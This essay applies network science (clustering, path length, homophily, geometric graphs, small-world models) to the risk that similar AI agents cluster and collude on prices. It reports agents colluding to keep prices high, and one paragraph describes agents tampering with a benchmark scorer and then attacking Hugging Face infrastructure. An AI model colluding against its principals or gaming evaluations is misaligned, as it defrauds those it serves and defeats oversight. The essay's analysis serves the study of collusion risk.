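# Similarity-Based Links, Network Clustering and Collusion Risk Among AI Agents

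## What is the worry, and which claims does it rest on?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts over many steps towards a goal. Most agents today run on a language model, and companies have started to let them buy and sell. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), a payments trade press article, describes agents that already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals. Agents that deal with one another form a network. Network researchers have long studied what happens when members prefer, or end up with, partners like themselves.

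Suppose a market has forty companies, each with an agent that sets its prices or places its orders. The agents can message one another to negotiate, and they may run on only four or five base models (the trained models underlying the agents). If agents on the same base model deal mostly with each other, their links might form tight groups, with only a few steps between any two agents in the market. Even if nobody at the companies intended it, agents in one group, where every member can see what the others charge, could reach an understanding to keep prices high, and it could spread quickly to the rest of the market.

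The claims behind this worry are already in the literature. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models, because few organisations can afford to train a leading one. They also think AI systems may come to interact more with each other than with people, for reasons such as availability, response speed and cost, and they want someone to monitor "the emergence of clusters of AI agents". *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) connects similarity to collusion directly, arguing that agents tuned from one model are more likely to converge on a shared Schelling point. A Schelling point is an option that parties settle on without talking because each expects the others to find it obvious, such as a round-number price. The paper cites earlier work for this claim and uses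 it as a premise for recommending that designers mix models and keep rotating agents.

According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), two agents on one base model can differ only in their context and their scaffolding, the software that feeds a model information and carries out its actions. In one Anthropic trial, 30 agents on the same model came online together to build a game, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents carry different histories and run on different developers' models. The forty purchasing agents would each know their own company's costs and suppliers, so they would not be near-copies of one another as those 30 were.

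### The terms, on a drawing of six agents

Suppose a network has six purchasing agents, drawn as dots. A, B and C run on one base model, and D, E and F run on another. Each agent is linked to the two others on its base model, and one more link joins C to D, making seven links in all.

A link is either a channel over which two agents can exchange messages or a recorded exchange between them. The two definitions can give different sets of links, since a company may open a channel that its agent never uses. An agent's degree is its number of links. A, B, E and F each have degree two, C and D each have degree three, and the average is 2.33.

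Clustering is the probability that two agents with a link to the same third agent also have a link to each other. Newman (2003), in *The structure and function of complex networks*, gives the formula:

clustering = 3 × (number of triangles) / (number of connected triples)

A connected triple is one agent together with two of its partners. An agent with two partners is at the centre of one triple, and an agent with three partners is at the centre of three. The drawing has four agents with two partners and two with three, so it has 4 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 10 triples. It also has two triangles, so clustering is 3 × 2 / 10 = 0.6. The factor of three appears because each triangle contains three triples, one centred on each corner.

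Many papers use the same name for a different measure, so a clustering figure is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used. These papers compute the fraction separately for each agent and then average over agents, which gives the mean local clustering. In the drawing, A, B, E and F each score 1 and C and D each score 1/3, so the mean is 0.78. Averaging this way gives more weight to agents with few links, and in large networks the two measures can differ greatly. For a network of film actors, Newman lists 0.20 for the global measure and 0.78 for the mean local one.

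Path length is the smallest number of links between two agents, averaged over all pairs. Of the fifteen pairs in the drawing, seven are one link apart, four are two apart (A and D, for instance) and four are three apart (A and E, for instance). The average is (7 + 8 + 12) / 15 = 1.8. Newman's formula also counts each agent's distance of zero to itself, which lowers the average to about 1.3, but the difference becomes negligible in large networks.

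Nine of the fifteen pairs depend on the single link between C and D. Without it, no message can get from one trio to the other. The usual convention leaves unreachable pairs out of the average, so the reported path length would fall from 1.8 to 1 even though the network had split in two. Readers of a path length for a real agent network therefore need to know what share of the pairs it covers.

Homophily is the tendency of similar agents to be linked. In the drawing, six of the seven links (86 per cent) join agents on the same base model, although only six of the fifteen possible pairs (40 per cent) share one. *Homophily as a process generating social networks* (Talaga and Nowak, 2020) distinguishes choice homophily, in which members prefer their own kind, from induced homophily, in which outside conditions bring similar members together, as geography and segregation do among people. Among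 agents, C might pick A and B from a directory because it favours text in the style of its own model. Or one vendor might have sold all three, on a platform that connects its customers' agents by default. The drawing would look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ, because retraining the model would not change the vendor's default setting.

Talaga and Nowak add that a snapshot doesn't show whether similarity led to a link or the link led to similarity, because people who talk to each other grow alike. Among agents, a match in base model cannot be the result of a link, because exchanging messages does not change which base model an agent runs on. The problem is just as bad for context, though, since two agents that have negotiated for a month share a good deal of it as a result.

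Degree assortativity is the correlation between the degrees of linked agents. It is positive when well-connected agents link to each other. It is negative when hubs, the agents or shared channels with far more links than most, link mainly to agents with few links. The network in the drawing has a slightly negative value, −0.17, because C and D have more links to agents of degree two than to each other. In Newman's survey, the value is 0.28 for the network of company directors and −0.19 for the Internet. The sign is a first hint of whether a network resembles a set of social circles or a few hubs with spokes.

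A small-world network is sparse, has high clustering, and has a path length that grows only with the logarithm of its size. A network of six nodes can't be classified either way, because the definition concerns how path length grows with network size. Talaga and Nowak point out that a formal test needs a model of how the network would look at other sizes, which a single measured network does not provide. They and Newman also call networks small-world based on path length alone. The looser usage matters for this worry because it includes networks with almost no clustering.

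Collusion occurs when agents coordinate for their own advantage against the interests of those they serve or of third parties. Economists call it explicit when the parties communicate, and tacit when each party watches what the others do and responds, without messages or an agreement. German petrol stations are a likely case of tacit collusion. Many adopted adaptive pricing software from 2017, and a study by Assad and colleagues, summarised by Hammond and colleagues, found that margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors and by 9 per cent across all markets with any competition. The study inferred collusion from the margins, and the software was far simpler than a language-model agent, but the case suggests that collusion may require little contact between the parties.

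Markets are the standard example, but the definition also covers other settings. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) describes an episode from July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents coordinated projects to tamper with the scorer of the benchmark they were working on, which ended in a successful cyberattack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Although no consumer overpaid, the agents were cooperating against the people who had set them the task.

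The distinction between explicit and tacit collusion may not apply well to AI agents. Hammond and colleagues doubt that it survives among agents that communicate so differently from humans, and *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) adds that it may be impossible to ascribe intent to an agent in the traditional sense. The distinction is still useful for studying networks, because explicit collusion takes place over links between agents, while tacit collusion can occur without links if the agents see each other's prices.

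### Why clustering in a sparse network needs an explanation

To know whether a clustering of 0.6 is high, one needs a figure for what chance would produce. The standard comparison is a purely random network, in which every pair of agents has a link with the same probability *p*, whatever other links exist. Pick two agents that share a partner. In such a network the shared partner is no clue at all, so the chance that they have a link to each other is still *p*. Clustering therefore equals *p*, as Albert and Barabási (2001), in *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, state. And since each of *n* agents has *n* − 1 possible partners, *p* is the mean degree divided by *n* − 1, or roughly

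random clustering ≈ mean degree / number of agents

If 1,000 agents have ten links each and the links are random, the chance that any two of an agent's partners are linked is 0.01. Ten partners make 45 pairs, so on average fewer than one pair is linked. With 10,000 agents and still ten links each, the chance drops to 0.001.

Path length, by contrast, grows slowly with the size of a random network. *Using graph concepts to understand the organization of complex systems* gives it as about ln(number of agents) / ln(mean degree). With ten links per agent, this is 3 for 1,000 agents, 4 for 10,000 and 6 for a million. An agent reaches ten others in one step, about a hundred in two and about a thousand in three, because few links lead back to agents already reached. Chance alone therefore produces short paths but not clusters, so if clustering stays well above zero as a sparse network grows, some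 process must be linking agents that already share a neighbor.

That claim depends on the network being sparse, which means that the mean degree grows more slowly than the number of members, so the share of possible links that exist shrinks towards zero. Human networks are sparse because a person can keep up only so many relationships. Agents have no such limit, and Hammond and colleagues expect networks of them to be much denser. If every agent in a market messages half of the others, clustering will be about 0.5 even with no preference or grouping. The six-agent drawing has the same problem. Seven of its fifteen possible links exist, so chance alone would give clustering of about 0.47, and the measured 0.6 is unremarkable.

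Company directors are a better example. Newman lists a network of 7,673 directors with an average of 14.4 links each. Its clustering is 0.59, about 300 times the 0.002 expected by chance, while its path length is 4.6, not far above the 3.4 expected in a random network. But homophily need not be the reason, because directors in this network are linked when they sit on the same board, so any three members of a board form a triangle. A group chat among a dozen agents would also create triangles, as would introductions, if agents tended to pass requests on to a partner's partner. High clustering in a sparse network suggests that the links are not random, and similarity is one possible cause. Mathematicians model similarity with random geometric graphs, which are networks whose nodes are points in a space and are more likely to be linked when they are close together.

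### Four claims

The worry about the forty companies runs together four claims that can be true or false independently:

1. Agents link mainly to similar agents, above all to agents on the same base model.
2. Linking by similarity produces both clusters and short paths.
3. Clusters and short paths make collusion easier.
4. Real deployments let links form in this way.

An experiment can test whether agents favour partners that run on their own base model by offering an agent several partners, varying the base model behind them and holding everything else fixed. Outside the laboratory, the observed share of same-model links has to be compared with the share that random linking would produce. If one base model ran 70 per cent of a market's agents and three others ran 10 per cent each, random linking would make about 52 per cent of all links same-model links (0.49 plus three times 0.01). Finding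 that half the links in this market were same-model would therefore show no homophily.

The claim that linking by similarity produces clusters and short paths is mathematical, so its truth does not depend on whether the nodes are people, firms or software. The clustering and the short paths need to be checked separately. In the six-agent drawing, all the triangles come from links between agents with the same base model, while every path between the two groups of three uses the one link made without regard to base model.

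The effect of links on collusion is the hardest to isolate, because similarity alone could cause agents to collude. A fair test would put the same agents in the same market and change only the links between them. Hammond and colleagues note that two agents' decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication, and a shared base model is an obvious common cause. Anthropic's agents, for example, kept matching prices through a public listings board after the company removed every direct channel between them. If similarity is enough by itself, a regulator who maps the links among pricing agents is not monitoring the main cause of collusion.

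The worry also depends on who chooses the links in practice. Passaro and colleagues, who argue that assessing the safety of multi-agent systems requires mapping who interacts with whom, name three influences on the pattern: top-down design, agents' own search for partners to delegate tasks to, and differences in how active agents are. Only the search for partners leaves much room for an agent's preferences. A purchasing agent that may write only to suppliers on its company's approved list does not choose whom it can contact, though the list could still favour suppliers whose agents came from the same vendor.

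## How does linking by similarity produce clusters?

Two agents that both resemble a third cannot be very different from each other. Suppose purchasing agents have a score from 0 to 100 for how readily they give way on price, and two agents are linked only if their scores differ by at most 5. The partners of an agent that scores 50 all score between 45 and 55, so no two of them differ by more than 10. This limit follows from the triangle inequality, which states that the distance between two points is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Many of the partners differ by at most 5, so they are also linked to each other and form triangles with the first agent.

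The inequality only sets an upper limit on how far apart two partners can be. Calculating the expected number of triangles requires a full model of how links form, and the random geometric graph is the simplest.

### Building the network

1. Choose one or more traits and place each agent as a point in the space they define. One trait gives a line and two give a plane.
2. Measure the distance between every pair of points.
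3. Turn each distance into a link probability with a connection function, which gives distant pairs a lower probability than close ones.
4. For each pair, decide at random whether the link exists, using that pair's probability and ignoring all other pairs.

Any clustering beyond chance comes from the positions, because having a partner in common does not itself affect whether B and C get a link.

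*Entropy of Soft Random Geometric Graphs in General Geometries* (Baker and Dettmann, 2026) traces the model to a 1961 paper by Gilbert, in which two nodes are linked whenever they lie less than a fixed distance apart. This gives a hard random geometric graph. Waxman later let the link probability decay gradually with distance, which makes the graph soft. The hard graph is a special case of the soft one, in which the link probability drops from one to zero at the cutoff. If the link probability does not depend on distance at all, the network is purely random. One family of link probability functions from the study of wireless networks, exp(−(*d*/*r*)^η), covers the whole range. At η = 0 every pair has the same link probability, and as η grows the function approaches a hard cutoff at distance *r*.

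### Three quarters on a line

The hard graph with one trait is easy to solve by hand. Agents are scattered evenly at random along a very long line, and two agents are linked if and only if they are within a distance *R* of each other. If agent A is at position zero, its partners lie between −*R* and *R*, and every position in that range is equally likely.

Now pick one partner, B, at a distance *x* to the right of A. A second partner, C, has a link to B only if C is no further left than *x* − *R*. C cannot be further right than *R*, or it would not be a partner of A. That leaves C a stretch of length 2*R* − *x*, out of the 2*R* in which A's partners can lie, so

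probability that B and C have a link = (2*R* − *x*) / 2*R* = 1 − *x*/2*R*

The probability falls from 1 when B is right next to A to 1/2 when B is at the edge of A's range. Since *x* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and *R*, its average is *R*/2, and the average probability is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

The calculation is the same for every agent away from the ends of the line, so the global and mean local measures of clustering agree. The level of clustering also does not depend on *R*, the number of agents or the number of links each one has. With 10,000 agents and ten links each, about 34 of the 45 pairs among an agent's partners are linked, compared with a fraction of 0.001 under random linking.

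### More traits, fewer triangles

With two traits, A's partners fill a circle of radius *R*. The partners also linked to B lie in the lens-shaped region where B's circle overlaps A's. Dall and Christensen, in *Random Geometric Graphs* (2002), averaged the area of this lens over B's possible positions and found a clustering of 1 − 3√3/(4π), or about 0.587.

The value is lower than on the line for two reasons. Most of a circle's area is near its rim, so B is on average two thirds of the way from A to the rim, rather than halfway. And when B is at the rim, the overlap covers only 39 per cent of A's circle, compared with half of A's range on the line.

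Both effects get stronger as the number of traits grows. Dall and Christensen's general formula gives a clustering coefficient of 0.469 for three traits, 0.380 for four, 0.176 for eight and 0.044 for sixteen. With sixteen traits, about 81 per cent of A's partners are in the outermost tenth of its range. Two of them chosen at random usually lie in different directions from A and are too far apart to link. When there are many ways to differ, two agents can each be fairly similar to a third and have little in common with each other. A coefficient of 0.044 is still far higher than chance would produce in a large sparse network, but it is much too low for tight groups.

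These figures assume that agents are spread evenly through the space. Real populations are uneven, and in simulations by Talaga and Nowak, clustering stayed stronger in spaces with many dimensions when the nodes formed natural groups.

How many traits matter among AI agents is an empirical question, and researchers have begun to measure distances between the underlying models. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) compares 32 models by giving them the same prompts, turning each answer into a list of 4,096 numbers, and averaging the distances between two models' answers to each prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) compares models by the probabilities they assign to the same set of responses.

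*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) provides the most useful result for clustering. It maps 80 runs of language models by how much their predicted continuations differ, using a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, unlike some measures of difference. Two axes account for 70 per cent of the spread on the map. If agents chose partners by closeness on those two axes, the formula would predict clustering nearer to 0.6 than to 0.04. But the map covers models on only one family of tasks. Agents also differ in their instructions, tools and history, and any of these could add traits that affect who links to whom.

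### A gradual cutoff

A hard cutoff is unrealistic, since an agent may sometimes deal with a dissimilar partner and pass over a similar one. Boguñá, Pastor-Satorras and colleagues, in *Emergence of clustering, correlations, and communities in a social network model* (2004), proposed a soft version, which Talaga and Nowak call the social distance attachment model. Its connection function is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*d*/*b*)^α)

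Here *d* is the distance between two agents, and *b* is the distance at which the link probability is exactly one half. The exponent α is the strength of homophily, and it controls how sharply the probability falls around *b*:

| Distance between the agents | Link probability, α = 2 | Link probability, α = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| *b*/2 | 0.80 | 0.996 |
| *b* | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2*b* | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| 4*b* | 0.06 | 0.000015 |

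The function is close to a hard cutoff when α = 8 but has a long tail when α = 2. The tail matters more than it appears to from the table, because an agent has many more distant candidates than near ones. On a long, evenly filled line, about 16 per cent of all links span more than 4*b* when α = 2, compared with about one in 100,000 when α = 8.

Long links rarely close triangles, so weaker homophily means less clustering. On a line, Boguñá and colleagues' formula gives a clustering of 1/3 for α = 2 and about 0.71 for α = 8, approaching 3/4 as α grows. As α falls towards 1, clustering falls to zero, because distant agents are so numerous that nearly all links go to them. If a single distance combines several traits, α must be greater than the number of traits for clustering to stay above zero in a very large network. An exponent of 2 would therefore give almost no clustering among very many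 agents that differ in four traits.

The other parameter, *b*, sets how many links there are. Anyone comparing weak and strong homophily needs to hold the mean degree fixed, or a difference in clustering might only reflect a difference in the number of links. For an evenly filled line with δ agents per unit of distance, Boguñá and colleagues give

mean degree = 2πδ*b* / (α sin(π/α))

With one agent per unit, a mean degree of ten requires *b* = 3.18 when α = 2 and *b* = 4.87 when α = 8. With a hard cutoff, *b* must be exactly 5, since each agent then links to five others on either side.

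Where agents are unevenly spread, there is no such formula, but a computer can search for the right value of *b*. Talaga and Nowak start from a guess and calculate the expected mean degree from the link probabilities of all pairs. They raise *b* if the result is too low and lower it if the result is too high. The search always succeeds because the mean degree climbs steadily from zero to the number of other agents as *b* grows.

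However, it can fail if many agents are at exactly the same point. Two agents at distance zero have a link probability of one whatever *b* is, so fifty identical agents would have at least 49 links each. Boguñá and colleagues rule this out by assuming that no two individuals are identical and that a larger population is also more diverse. That is reasonable for people, but software can be copied exactly, and adding a thousand copies of an agent to a market does not make the market more diverse.

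Clustering also depends on how traits combine. Talaga and Nowak compute one joint distance, so two agents need to be fairly close on every trait. Boguñá and colleagues instead calculate a link probability for each trait and take a weighted average, so agents who are close on one trait have a fair chance of a link. The second rule produces far fewer triangles. Suppose there are two equally important traits with hard cutoffs, in a large sparse network. Two partners of an agent A match A on the same trait half the time. When they do, they are within range of each other on that trait with probability 3/4, and being close on one trait gives them a link with probability 1/2. Clustering is therefore 1/2 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 0.19, instead of 0.587. The lower figure is the better estimate if agents pick some partners for a shared industry and others for a shared negotiating style.

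Besides triangles, the model produces positive degree assortativity, meaning that agents with many partners tend to be linked to each other. This happens because random placement leaves some stretches of the line more crowded than others. An agent in a crowded stretch has many partners, and so do those partners, because they are in the same stretch.

### Does clustering prove that similar agents link?

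In *Clustering means geometry in networks*, Krioukov (2016) asked whether we can also reason in the other direction, from clusters to similarity. If a network is sparse and has many triangles, must its nodes be points in some space?

Many different processes could produce networks with a given amount of clustering, so Krioukov looked for the least biased ensemble. An ensemble assigns a probability to every possible network, and the least biased one has the highest entropy among those that meet the stated constraints, so it assumes as little as possible beyond them. Krioukov required every node to have the same expected degree and the same expected number of triangles, and let each pair link independently with its own probability. Fixing only the total number of links and triangles does not work, because the triangles in the least biased ensemble then form one dense clump, unlike those in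 real networks.

Maximising entropy under these constraints gives an equation in which the link probability of two nodes depends on their expected number of shared partners. When nodes lie on a line and link probability drops fairly sharply at a cutoff distance, this number falls almost linearly with the distance between two nodes, reaching zero at twice the cutoff. It therefore serves as a measure of distance, and a soft random geometric graph on a line approximately solves the equation. The graph's connection function is 1/(1 + e^(β(*d* − μ))), an S-shaped curve much like that of Boguñá and colleagues, where μ plays the role of *b* and β sets the steepness.

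The result is striking because the constraints do not involve space or similarity, but it holds only under strong conditions. The approximation requires clustering near the maximum of 3/4, and it becomes exact only in the limit of a hard cutoff. Every node must also have the same expected degree, which excludes hubs. Even when all these conditions hold, a node's position on the line is a mathematical coordinate that need not correspond to any trait an investigator could name.

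The most doubtful assumption for agents is that pairs link independently. Aliakbarisani, Boguñá and Serrano (2025), in *Clustering Does Not Always Imply Latent Geometry*, argue that Krioukov's conclusion depends on it. They prove that if pairs link independently, geometric networks with a heavy-tailed degree distribution keep the same structure after the nodes with the fewest links are removed. They then generated networks of 50,000 nodes by rewiring links until clustering reached a chosen level. Those networks had many triangles but did not keep the same structure when nodes were removed in this way, so no underlying space of this kind could have produced them.

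Shared groups are one common source of links that are not independent. *Properties of highly clustered networks*, by Newman, models a network in which two members of the same group are linked with a fixed probability and agents with no group in common are never linked. Suppose an operator assigns 10,000 agents at random to 1,000 group chats of ten, and any two agents in a chat exchange messages with probability 0.6. Clustering is 0.6, about a thousand times the level expected by chance, although the agents in a chat have nothing in common except the chat. If the chat itself counts as a trait, the network is homophilous by definition, but that gives no reason to think that the agents in a chat behave alike.

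Hubs can also close triangles, even when pairs link independently. Catanzaro, van der Hofstad and Garlaschelli prove in *Clustering without geometry in sparse networks with independent edges* (2026) that a network with sufficiently extreme hubs has high mean local clustering without any geometry. Most agents in such a network link only to hubs, and the hubs link to each other. Global clustering, however, goes to zero as the network grows. For example, suppose two coordinating agents link to each other and to each of 1,000 ordinary agents, which have no other links. Each ordinary agent's two partners are linked, so mean local clustering is 0.998, but global clustering is 0.003.

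The chance level of clustering used to judge a network should therefore account for uneven degrees. Newman and Park made this correction for a food web of 92 species in *Why social networks are different from other types of networks*. Its degrees alone predict a clustering of 0.47, and the measured value is 0.40, so there is no excess clustering to explain. For the company directors, the same correction raises the chance figure only to 0.0035, so almost all of their clustering must have another source. Newman and Park point to shared groups.

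Introductions are harder to separate from similarity, because repeated introductions create dense patches that look like groups of similar agents even if the agents are not alike. In *Disentangling homophily, community structure and triadic closure in networks*, Peixoto (2021) took a random network of 100 nodes with no groups and added links between nodes that shared a partner. A standard method for finding groups then detected five groups.

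Peixoto's alternative sorts links into those that follow from group membership and those that close a triangle around a common partner, and selects the explanation that describes the network most briefly. In a network of students who worked together on homework, the standard method found nine groups. Peixoto's found one, which suggests that the students had no prior leaning towards particular groups and mostly teamed up with their partners' partners. Among American college football teams, which play mainly within their own conferences, both methods found the same eleven groups, and these accounted for all the triangles without any links formed through common partners. Peixoto's method can thus find different explanations for two networks rich in triangles from a single snapshot of each, but only by assuming a particular model of how groups and common partners produce links.

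Language models may well choose partners by both similarity and shared contacts. *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (2024) reports that models asked to choose links usually favour candidates with whom they share contacts, although similarity has the larger effect. The two tendencies can reinforce each other. If an agent's first few partners are slightly more similar to it than average, the partners they introduce will be too, and *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks* (2018) finds that introductions can greatly amplify a small initial preference for similarity. A high share of links between similar agents would then overstate the agents' own preference for similarity.

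Message logs carry timestamps, which gives investigators of agent networks an advantage over those who study friendships. For each link, they can check whether the two agents already had a partner in common when they first made contact. If most first contacts between agents with no common partner are still between similar agents, introductions cannot explain the pattern, though a shared platform or group chat could.

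## When does it also produce short paths?

A link between similar agents often joins two agents that are already close together, so it tends to close a triangle but does little to shorten the path between agents that are far apart. Strong homophily alone therefore produces clusters, but it does not reliably produce the short paths that a small-world network also has. Short paths usually require some links formed regardless of similarity, though very few can be enough.

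### Rerouting one link in a hundred

In a simple example, 1,000 agents are ordered by a single trait and spaced evenly around a ring, each linked to its ten nearest neighbours, five on either side. A ring has no ends, so no agents need separate treatment. Newman's *Models of the Small World* gives the clustering of such a ring as 3(*z* − 2) / 4(*z* − 1), where *z* is the number of links per agent. With ten links it is 0.67, and it approaches 3/4 as *z* grows.

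A message on this ring moves at most five places per step, so it needs 100 steps to reach the agent on the opposite side. The average over all pairs is about 50 steps. Doubling the number of agents would double the path lengths. A random network with the same number of agents and links has an average path length of only 3.2, but its clustering is 0.01.

Human networks appear to combine the ring's clusters with the random network's short paths. In the late 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram gave people in Nebraska letters for a Boston stockbroker, which they could pass on only to someone they knew by first name. The letters that arrived had taken about six steps on average. In 1998 Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz proposed an explanation. They started from a ring and gave each link a fixed probability of having one end moved to a randomly chosen agent.

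| Share of links rerouted | Clustering | Path length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 50 |
| 1 per cent | 0.65 | about 9 |
| 1.6 per cent | 0.64 | 7.4 |
| 25 per cent | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| All | 0.01 | 3.2 |

The path lengths come from Watts and Strogatz's simulations, as reported by Newman, except for the 1 per cent row, which is an estimate based on counting how many agents a message reaches at each step. The clustering figures for partial rerouting follow from the fact that a triangle survives only if none of its three links moves, so rerouting a share *p* of the links multiplies clustering by about (1 − *p*)³. The textbook *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008) gives roughly 1 to 10 per cent as the range in which clustering is still very high and paths are already short.

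The two columns respond so differently because moving a link breaks only a few triangles but shortens the paths between many pairs of agents. Each link on the ring belongs to six triangles on average, so moving 50 of the 5,000 links breaks at most 300 of the 10,000 triangles. But each moved link becomes a shortcut between dissimilar agents, which shortens paths for all the agents near either end. About nine in ten agents have no shortcut, so most companies that inspected their own agent's contacts would see nothing unusual.

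Newman, Moore and Watts, in *Mean-field solution of the small-world network model*, worked out how path length depends on the number of shortcuts. They added shortcuts to the ring and kept all the original links, so that no part of the ring could become cut off. Starting from one agent, the region within reach spreads around the ring in both directions. Whenever its edge meets a shortcut, a new region starts somewhere else and spreads too. The regions multiply until they run into each other and fill the ring. With *x* shortcuts, the path length as a fraction of its original value is

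2 / √(*x*² + 2*x*) × artanh √(*x* / (*x* + 2))

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. By this formula, 3.5 shortcuts halve the path length and 44 cut it to a tenth. Newman's review gives 5.5 and 56 instead. The formula is only approximate when shortcuts are few, so the higher figure for halving is probably the safer one. The formula also counts a shortcut as taking no time, which makes it too optimistic when shortcuts are dense. For the ring of 1,000 agents with 50 shortcuts it gives a path length of 4.5, about half the estimate in the table.

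The size of the network does not appear in the formula, so about half a dozen shortcuts would halve the path length on a ring of a million agents as well. That would not make the ring a small world, since half of a very long path is still long and still grows in proportion to the number of agents. For logarithmic growth, the number of shortcuts has to grow with the network. If there is a fixed ratio φ of shortcuts to ordinary links, and each agent has *k* neighbours on either side, then *N* agents have *Nk*φ shortcuts. For large *N*, the formula then gives

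path length ≈ ln(2*Nk*φ) / (4*k*²φ)

which grows only with the logarithm of *N*.

Small markets have short paths even without shortcuts. Forty purchasing agents on a ring with six links each are 3.8 steps apart on average, compared with about 2 in a random network. Shortcuts matter for networks of thousands of agents, where a purely local network would have paths of dozens or hundreds of steps.

### Simulations with more traits

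The ring has one trait, perfectly even spacing and a hard cutoff. Talaga and Nowak tested much more varied conditions with the social distance attachment model, in which link probability falls gradually with distance. They tuned the model to a mean degree of 30 throughout and varied five things:

- the number of nodes: 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000
- the number of traits, or dimensions: 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16
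- the distribution of traits: uniform, four round groups of equal size, or lognormal (a skewed distribution often used for incomes)
- the strength of homophily, α: 2, 4, 8 or infinite, the last being a hard cutoff
- rerouting: none, or 1 per cent of links

They ran each of the 480 combinations ten times, for 4,800 runs in total. For each combination, they drew two sets of traits and built five networks from each set. To reroute a link, they deleted it and linked one of its two nodes to a node chosen at random from all those it had no link to.

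Clustering rose with homophily under all three distributions. With one or two traits, it stayed about the same as networks grew, but with more traits it was markedly lower and declined slowly with size. Rerouting 1 per cent of the links did not meaningfully change clustering.

Without rerouting, path length grew faster than the logarithm of network size in some settings, and Talaga and Nowak conclude that strong homophily based on few traits can conflict directly with short paths. With 1 per cent of links rerouted, they found that path length grew logarithmically in every setting. The correlation between path length and the logarithm of network size ranged from 0.969 to 1, with a median of 0.996.

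Those correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. The four sizes span only a factor of eight, and over that range almost any steady growth looks roughly logarithmic. A path length that doubled whenever the network doubled, as on the ring without shortcuts, would still have a correlation of 0.96 with the logarithm of size. One that grew as the square root of size would have a correlation of 0.99. The theory of shortcuts is a better reason to accept the conclusion. Rerouting 1 per cent of links creates about 150 shortcuts among 1,000 nodes and 1,200 among 8,000, so their number grows in proportion to the network.

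The simulations also produced positive degree assortativity. It rose with homophily and network size, fell on average as traits were added, and barely changed with rerouting. It also depended heavily on how degrees were distributed. In a further 8,639 runs, all with 1 per cent rerouting, Talaga and Nowak fixed the degrees in advance, so that similarity affected only who linked to whom. Assortativity was then close to zero when degrees varied little and about 0.3 under one skewed distribution. Clustering was mostly lower than before but still clearly present.

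Since homophily never led to clearly negative assortativity, they propose a rule of thumb that if a network's assortativity is significantly negative, homophily cannot be the main process that formed it. They describe the rule as greatly oversimplified, and it can mislead when a designer adds hubs to a network based on similarity. Suppose a platform adds one coordinating agent to the original ring and links it to all 1,000 others. Assortativity would fall to −0.09, or to −0.5 with ten such coordinators, even though every original agent would still have links to its ten nearest neighbours. An investigator could remove the coordinators from the data and apply the rule to the remaining network.

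### How fast link probability can fall

In some of the simulations, paths stayed short without rerouting because the model makes a few long links when α is finite. Whether there are enough of them to keep paths short depends on α and the number of traits. Mathematicians have studied this question in long-range percolation, a model in which the nodes are points on a grid and each pair is linked independently with some probability. At long distances, that probability falls as distance to the power −α. The connection function in the simulations falls off in the same way at long distances, so a grid with *m* dimensions can stand for agents with *m* traits.

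Kosmidis, Havlin and Bunde (2008), in *Structural properties of spatially embedded networks*, simulated networks of this kind with one and two dimensions and a mean degree of about four. Boguña, Krioukov and colleagues (2019), in *Small worlds and clustering in spatial networks*, derived the same three regimes for sparse networks in any number of dimensions:

| Exponent α | Clustering in a very large network | Growth of path length |
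|---|---|---|
| Below *m* | Falls to zero | Logarithm of size |
| Between *m* and 2*m* | Stays above zero | A power of the logarithm |
| Above 2*m* | Stays above zero | A power of size |

The upper threshold comes from counting the longest links. If *N* agents fill an *m*-dimensional space evenly, the space is about *N*^(1/*m*) across. On the order of *N*² pairs are about that far apart, and each pair is linked with probability on the order of *N*^(−α/*m*). The expected number of links that span the space is therefore on the order of *N*^(2 − α/*m*), which grows with *N* if α is below 2*m* and shrinks towards zero if α is above it. With a million agents and one trait, this gives about 1,000 spanning links for α = 1.5, about one for α = 2, and a one-in-a-million chance of any for α = 3.

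A few spanning links do not guarantee short paths, because a message first has to reach one of them. Biskup (2004) showed how links of many lengths combine in *On the scaling of the chemical distance in long-range percolation models*. For example, suppose α = 1.5 and two agents are a million places apart on one trait, each in the middle of a neighbourhood about 1,000,000^0.75, or roughly 32,000, places wide. There are about 32,000² = 10⁹ pairs with one agent in each neighbourhood, and each pair is linked with a probability of about 1,000,000^(−1.5) = 10⁻⁹. If the neighbourhoods are slightly wider, at least one link between them is almost certain.

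Using that link leaves two gaps to cross, one at each end, each no more than about 32,000 places long. The same argument bridges each of them with a link that leaves gaps of about 2,400 places, then 340, then 79. Each round doubles the number of links in the path but raises the length of the gaps to the power 0.75, so very few rounds are needed. The number of rounds grows as the logarithm of the logarithm of the distance, and doubling that many times gives a power of the logarithm. Biskup proved that for α between *m* and 2*m*, the number of steps between two typical connected nodes grows as

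(log distance)^Δ, with Δ = log 2 / log(2*m*/α)

to leading order. Benjamini and Berger, and separately Coppersmith, Gamarnik and Sviridenko, had already proved that even the longest of the shortest paths grows no faster than some power of the logarithm. Their best lower bound was the logarithm itself, which left open whether paths in this range might be as short as in a random network. Since Δ is always greater than one, Biskup's theorem rules that out.

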